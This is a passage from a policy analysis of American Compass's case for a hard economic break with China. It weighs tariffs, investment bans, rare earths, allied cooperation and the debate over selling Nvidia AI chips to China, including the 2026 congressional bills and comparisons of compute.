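The proposed limits on goods trade are milder. Members of the World Trade Organization normally charge one another their lowest standard tariffs, known as most-favoured-nation treatment, and Congress made that status permanent for China in 2000. American Compass would revoke it, moving Chinese goods to the much higher rates that the United States applies to a few countries, including Russia. American Compass would also add a tariff on any product that China dominates until China's share fell to an acceptable level. Cass and Rodriguez noted that the United States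 imported $537 billion of Chinese goods in 2022 and sold China only $154 billion. They said China covered the difference by acquiring American assets, which is why they treat trade and investment as one problem.

### Would a narrower policy do?

Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, gives a good defence of the narrower approach in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026), an excerpt from his book. He argues for "selective decoupling", in which the United States would stop whatever helps the Chinese military, including sales of the best AI chips, and keep trading where Americans gain. China depends on foreign trade more than the United States depends on China, he says, so trade gives Beijing something to lose by invading Taiwan. *The Real China Trump Card* (Brooks and Vagle, 2025) makes a hawkish version of this argument, that Washington should save an economic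 cutoff for a crisis, since it can't threaten to cut ties it has already cut.

American Compass concedes that the Biden administration's controls on chipmaking equipment "significantly handicapped the Chinese industry", but argues that narrow rules leave too many gaps. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved more than $60 billion of exports to the telecoms company Huawei and $40 billion to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, although both were on its restricted list. The department refused less than 1% of the applications. Its list had 1,167 names and the Treasury's list of companies closed to American investors had 68, but only 14 appeared on both.

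These figures show that officials enforced the rules weakly. A ban by default should help by shifting the burden of proof to companies, but officials would still grant exceptions, and the same companies would lobby for them. The case for a general ban is therefore stronger when the harm comes from ordinary business, as with Apple, than when the government can name the technology it wants to protect.

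Brian Deese, who ran the National Economic Council under Biden, objected in September 2026 that a general ban would also keep Chinese knowledge out of the United States. Huxiu's *美国前经济高官迪斯：要重振工业，无法将中国拒之门外* (2026) presented his article in Chinese. His model is a battery plant in Michigan that Ford owns and operates using technology licensed from CATL, the Chinese battery maker. He points out that China caught up in electric cars partly by inviting Tesla to build there, and that General Motors learned Japanese production methods from a joint venture with Toyota. For riskier Chinese investments, he suggests separate American boards and barriers to sharing information.

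Cass opposed Chinese investment in a March 2026 letter to Trump, which American Compass published. He warned that Chinese companies would steal American technology, use subsidies to undercut their rivals and then move the important work back to China. He also argued that Western companies would expect this and not risk building their own American factories. This last point is his best, because subsidised competition could defeat the purpose of the policy. The warning about theft is weaker for batteries, where the Chinese companies are ahead.

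Cass's own evidence supports Deese's argument here. *A Grand Strategy of Reciprocity* (Cass 2025) cites an Australian think tank's finding that the United States led China in 60 of 64 advanced technologies in the mid-2000s, while China led in 57 by 2023. The think tank measures influential research papers, not products, so the figures may exaggerate China's lead. But the more China leads, the more Americans lose from a ban on sharing technology. The Ford licence, which leaves an American company in control, is the kind of exception a sensible hard break would need.

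### The cost, and the problem of rare earths

Cass and Rodriguez called the usual estimates of the cost of a break "wildly overstated". They said Trump's first-term tariffs had cut imports of the affected Chinese goods while barely, if at all, visibly affecting American prices. That is too optimistic, because the economists Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that American importers paid almost all of the 2018 tariffs, even if shoppers did not always notice. Cass was more candid in 2025, when he wrote that some products would cost more, some businesses would lose suppliers or customers, and Americans would have to consume less to pay for new factories.

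McFaul estimates that a sharp decoupling would cost more than $1 trillion in American sales over ten years. That is about $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of a $30 trillion economy, and a country might reasonably pay that for security. But the estimate covers lost sales, and the greater danger is a sudden shortage of something American factories cannot replace.

Rare earths are the obvious example. These metals go into powerful magnets, batteries and aircraft electronics, and China mined about 70% of the world's supply in 2022, against 14% for the United States. In 2025 Beijing began restricting exports of them. FXStreet (2025) reported that under a truce that October, China delayed new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its own restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted list. Washington gave up part of a narrow control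 to keep the metals coming. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* describes the result as "mutually assured supply chain disruption".

Cass takes the episode as proof that depending on China is dangerous, and he is right. But it also shows the risk of cutting ties before the United States has other mines, refineries and magnet plants, since China could then do the most damage at the moment of the break. American Compass proposes a development bank and other support for new supplies, and says the break will take time, but it does not say which restrictions should wait until those supplies exist.

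### Allies

In 2023 American Compass said the United States should seek allies' help but go ahead even without it. The United States can keep Chinese money out of its own market without them, but it cannot keep technology from China if Japanese and European companies sell the same things. American Compass told companies worried about falling behind foreign rivals that leaving China would be the best thing that could happen to them. It pointed to the decline of Intel, Boeing and General Electric after they turned to offshoring and shareholder payouts. Those companies had other problems too, including Intel's failure to win the smartphone market.

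In late 2025, Cass proposed a strategy of reciprocity that would give allies access to the American market on three conditions: they take primary responsibility for their own defence, keep their total trade roughly in balance, and exclude China. The last condition means banning investment to and from China, and countries that refused would face tariffs. Cass argued that American companies gain little from open trade with Japan if they meet subsidised Chinese competitors there, or with Malaysia if its exports contain Chinese parts sold below cost. He also criticised Trump for confronting every country at once and "needlessly" antagonising allies.

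Other countries have reasons to worry about Chinese exports. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts China's goods surplus with the rest of the world at $1.2 trillion. But the response to American pressure has been mixed. Mexico moved to raise tariffs on Chinese goods in 2025, and the Chinese carmaker BYD shelved plans for a large plant there. Canada made a trade deal with China, and in January 2026 Trump threatened Canada with a 100% tariff. McFaul expects poorer countries to keep buying cheap Chinese cars and AI models whatever Washington says, and notes that the West failed to isolate even Russia's much smaller economy. American Compass had cited the sanctions on Russia as proof that a hard break was possible, but they proved only that the United States could cut its own ties, not that it could make other countries do the same.

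### American policy by late 2026

Congress has moved slightly towards Cass on investment. Scissors (2024), in *Funding Your Opponent’s Technology Is Not Competing*, complained to a congressional commission that American money was flowing into Chinese chipmakers while taxpayers subsidised chip production at home. In December 2025 Congress passed its first law creating a programme to restrict investment abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), the programme covers chips, AI, quantum computing, supercomputers and hypersonic systems, but exempts publicly traded shares. Investment in other fields remains legal, so the law is a form of de-risking. Within three months, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) was calling for further action.

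Trump has moved the other way. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, noted that China promised to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and that the official statements did not mention China's industrial subsidies. Cass can accept aircraft sales, since he wants more balanced trade, but a board to discuss investment is hard to reconcile with his letter two months earlier. Trump went further in September and welcomed the prospect of Chinese car plants, although a Biden-era rule still effectively banned them, according to Shepardson (2026) in *Trump says he would be OK with China building cars in US*.

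Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, their third meeting that year. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that their earlier meetings had produced a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs and extended the truce to 10 January 2027. Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, had warned that month in *Last Chance for Republicans on China* (2026) that his side faced "near-total failure" unless it passed serious legislation before the new Congress took office.

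## Should American firms sell AI chips to China?

Cass and the supporters of de-risking agree that China should not get the best AI chips. The argument is over slightly older or weaker chips, where Cass's opponents are Nvidia and the Trump administration, which has changed its position several times.

Most of the dispute concerns two generations of Nvidia chips. Hopper, which dates from 2022, includes the H100, the improved H200 and the H20, a weaker version for China. Its successor, Blackwell, is more powerful and includes the B200 and B300.

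### From ban to licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, banned sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia later designed the H20 to stay under the limits. It has much less processing power than an H100, but its fast memory suits it to running finished AI models. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. Beijing told Chinese companies to stop ordering the chips at about the same time.

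In July 2025, Cass signed a letter against the reversal. He also wrote in the Washington Post that the administration was about to squander a hard-won lead "in pursuit of short-term profit".

Trump went further in December 2025 and approved sales of the H200. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began licensing these sales case by case and required exporters to certify that American customers would not face shortages. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a tariff on imports was legally safer than a share of export revenue.

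On 14 January 2026 Cass told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the United States must deny its adversaries advanced computing power. He then said he had copied the passage word for word from the administration's AI Action Plan. He said business executives had reshaped the policy in private, and he asked Congress to take charge of it.

For months, almost no H200s reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was mostly responsible for the delay. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first chips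 reached the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent in August, under Chinese import licences. Each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China.

The policy tightened in November, after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, briefly stepped down as chief executive because of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. BIS then restricted remote access, which had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad without importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences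 for many sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

Nvidia stopped shipping Hopper chips to China that month, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In early December, after Nvidia had stopped, the government still allowed these sales case by case.

### "Stop Selling the Rope"

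The fullest case for a ban is American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, a late 2025 paper that the group also calls "Stop Selling the Rope". It begins with compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. A country with more compute can use AI in more laboratories, factories and offices, so American Compass expects the economic benefits to grow with compute. China's army wants AI for missile guidance, target detection and drone swarms. Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the army access to civilian technology, so American Compass treats any sale to a Chinese company as support for the military.

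That is a good reason to distrust promises of civilian use. But a military needs far fewer chips than a whole economy and can take first pick of the country's supply, so a ban would probably slow Chinese companies more than the Chinese military.

American Compass adds that chips are in short supply. Huang said in August 2025 that "everything's sold out", and chipmakers also lacked high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor. While factories cannot fill all their orders, a chip sold to China is one an American buyer does not get. This is the most convincing part of the case, and Nvidia has since supported it. Nvidia executive Colette Kress said in November that losing business linked to China would not hurt total revenue, because other customers were waiting for newer chips. The argument would lose its force if supply caught up with demand.

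The rest of the case is historical. American Compass says China acquires foreign technology, learns to make it, takes over the world market and then uses its dominance as a weapon. It cites solar panels, where China's share passed 80%, and lithium-ion batteries, where it is 75%. The comparison fits chipmaking equipment better than chips. The local partner in a joint venture learns how to make the product, but a finished processor reveals little about how to manufacture it. American Compass partly allows for this by calling imported chips a "bridge" that would let Chinese AI companies keep growing until Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, could supply them.

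The paper recommends five measures:

- Ban sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and ban remote access to them.
- Ban sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China.
- Give BIS more money for enforcement, since the profits from three reported smuggling cases came to more than double its yearly enforcement budget.
- Require technology that verifies the location of controlled chips and machines.
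- Set up a secure channel for people who want to report smuggling.

The equipment ban may matter most in the long run. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese fabs instead use ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines and repeat steps to make smaller features, which takes longer and produces more faulty chips. China accounted for 70% of ASML's sales of these older machines in 2024. American Compass would use a rule that lets Washington restrict foreign products made with American technology, but would first give allies a chance to impose their own controls.

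### The three bills

Congress has turned much of this programme into three bills. In August 2026 American Compass and two other conservative groups wrote to House leaders to support adding all three to the annual defence bill. The table lists the terms negotiators had reached by early December.

| Bill | Main effect | House Foreign Affairs Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | 42–2 |
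| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sold abroad | 42–0 |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, after allies have had 150 days to align their rules | 36–8 |

The White House and the technology industry opposed the bills in August, as Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*. But on 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to join the defence package, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. His committee questioned Huang shortly afterwards. Congress still had to vote on the final text.

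A similar effort failed the year before. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have put the scarcity argument into law by requiring chipmakers to serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored it, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign.

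The new bills are weaker than what American Compass proposed. The government could still license H200s unless Congress objected, and ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. But the bills would make it much harder for a president to trade away the ban on Blackwell chips in negotiations with Beijing.

### How large is the American lead?

American Compass estimates that the United States produced the equivalent of 3.67 million B300 chips in 2025. The figure must count chips designed by American firms, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips, mostly 910Cs. If one B300 does the work of five 910Cs, American output equals 18.4 million 910Cs, about 23 times Huawei's.

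The size of the lead depends heavily on how many 910Cs equal one B200. American Compass also reports that 300,000 910Cs match 100,000 B200s. At that three-to-one rate, the lead would be about 14 to 1.

The gap in installed compute is much smaller. The United States hosts about 75% of the world's total and China 14%, according to the paper, a ratio of a little over 5 to 1. Cass used this comparison when he told Congress of a "five-fold advantage". Production figures cover one year, while installed compute includes machines that China bought earlier. Many of those contain Nvidia chips, which count as American production but as Chinese compute. American companies also sell chips to the rest of the world.

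The lead of 23 to 1 therefore indicates how far behind China would be with only its own chips, while the lead of 5 to 1 indicates how far behind it is with foreign chips as well. Even the second figure may overstate the American lead. It comes from the research group Epoch AI, which counts the large AI computers it can identify and sorts them by location, so a Malaysian data centre used by Chinese customers does not add to China's share.

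The production gap is forecast to be even wider in 2026. In his June *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, former National Security Council official David Feith cited a forecast of 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, a lead of between 43 and 111 to 1 (Feith, 2026). Huawei's 2025 output was equivalent to about 160,000 B300s at the five-to-one rate, so the forecast implies that its production would at best stay flat and could fall by more than half, mainly because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The forecast leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, so it overstates the lead over China as a whole.

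Cass writes in the Washington Post that the controls are working because the American share of compute rose from 51% to 74% after October 2022, while China's fell from 33% to 14%. But the United States also had an enormous building boom in those years, which would have cut China's share even without controls. China's total compute could also have grown while its share fell. If world compute grew tenfold from 100 units, China's rose from 33 units to 140 and America's from 51 to 740.

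Comparing China with the rest of the world roughly separates the two causes. The rest of the world's share fell by a quarter, from 16% to 12%, even though most of these countries could buy American chips fairly freely. If China's share had also fallen by a quarter, it would have ended at about 25%. By this estimate, the American boom explains 8 points of China's 19-point fall, and factors specific to China explain the other 11. The controls are the most obvious factor, since Chinese companies ordered $16 billion of H20s in early 2025 alone. But China's weak economy and growing secrecy about its data centres could also account for part of the drop. Cass is probably right that the controls worked, though the figures he quotes make them look nearly twice as effective as this comparison suggests.

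### The case for selling

Nvidia's case for selling to China is partly about software. Most AI developers write programs with Nvidia's tools, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes work. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei has fewer customers to learn from and will find it harder to sell abroad. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on a podcast in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

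Huang was more careful in his December testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). He said the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, but also that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than anyone else.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that sales in China help pay for research, since each generation of chips costs more to design than the last. If American companies leave, that money goes to Huawei. The administration has also had a diplomatic motive. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that in November Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. China's hold on rare earths makes such a conflict a serious worry.

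Cass told Congress that the industry's arguments "range from contradictory to nonsensical". He complained that companies say American technology will become permanently dominant in China, and also that China is catching up so fast that they may as well profit while they can. This is only a debating point, because different people can hold the two views. His argument about research funding is stronger, because Nvidia is already one of the world's most profitable companies and investors are eager to give the industry more money. As long as Nvidia has a backlog, other customers will replace most of what it loses by leaving China.

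On software, American Compass replies that even American companies resist dependence on Nvidia. The largest cloud providers design their own chips, and leading AI laboratories are learning to use several kinds. The Chinese government has stronger reasons to do the same and doesn't need to profit from it.

Cass favours local content rules because a protected home market can build up an industry. By the same reasoning, an American ban on chip sales to China could strengthen Huawei by giving it a protected home market. This is a better argument for Nvidia than the ones Cass answers.

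Two facts weaken this objection. Huawei is short of machines and memory, so extra orders do not let it make many more chips. And Beijing protects Huawei anyway. The Chinese government refused most H200 deliveries in 2026, and a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News thinks Beijing wants to build demand for Chinese chips. American companies cannot keep Chinese developers on American systems if Beijing will not let the chips in.

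Beijing's refusal also counts against Cass's warning that selling the H200 would be an error "of world-historical proportions". If we guess a price of $30,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales comes to about 80,000 chips, or around 4% of China's existing compute. Unlimited sales could have done far more damage, but the policy he attacked mattered less than the chips China got by other routes.

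### Smuggled chips and Chinese models

Feith cites an estimate that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. A B300 has roughly the computing power of two and a half to four H100s, so smugglers probably brought in at least as much computing power as the forecast expects Huawei to produce in 2026. In March prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted chips to China through Malaysia. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told the Senate hearing he believed smuggling was taking place.

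Smuggling on this scale shows that many chips get past the ban. It also weakens Nvidia's argument, because Chinese companies would not pay smugglers if Huawei could meet their needs. Many Chinese developers have stayed on American systems despite the ban, so Nvidia has kept them on its software without legal sales. The sensible response is to enforce the ban better, which Huang now says he wants too. Location tracking would help, but only with chips that carry it.

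Chinese chips have not caught up with American ones. Feith says Huawei's newest processor still trails the H100, and that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. James reports that domestic chips are nonetheless taking over the Chinese market. Both can be true, because a company can dominate a market with few other suppliers and still make too few chips. Feith also points out that China came to lead in batteries, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so controls cannot be the main reason it pursues self-sufficiency. But those successes also show that China often catches up eventually, and nobody knows how many years the controls will delay it.

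The quality of Chinese models is the hardest evidence for Cass to explain. By late 2026 the best of them were only some months behind the leading American ones, and many were free to download. If a five-to-one advantage in compute produces such a short lead, compute may be less decisive than he believes. Chip controls also do not stop distillation, which Chinese laboratories have used and in which developers question a stronger model many times and train their own on its answers.

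A laboratory can train an excellent model with a modest number of chips, but it needs many more to serve millions of users. American Compass notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek lost market share when it ran short of H20s. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centres outside China. American Compass predicts that China will fall further behind as each generation of models needs more compute. This prediction has not yet had a fair test, because Chinese laboratories have been using American chips.
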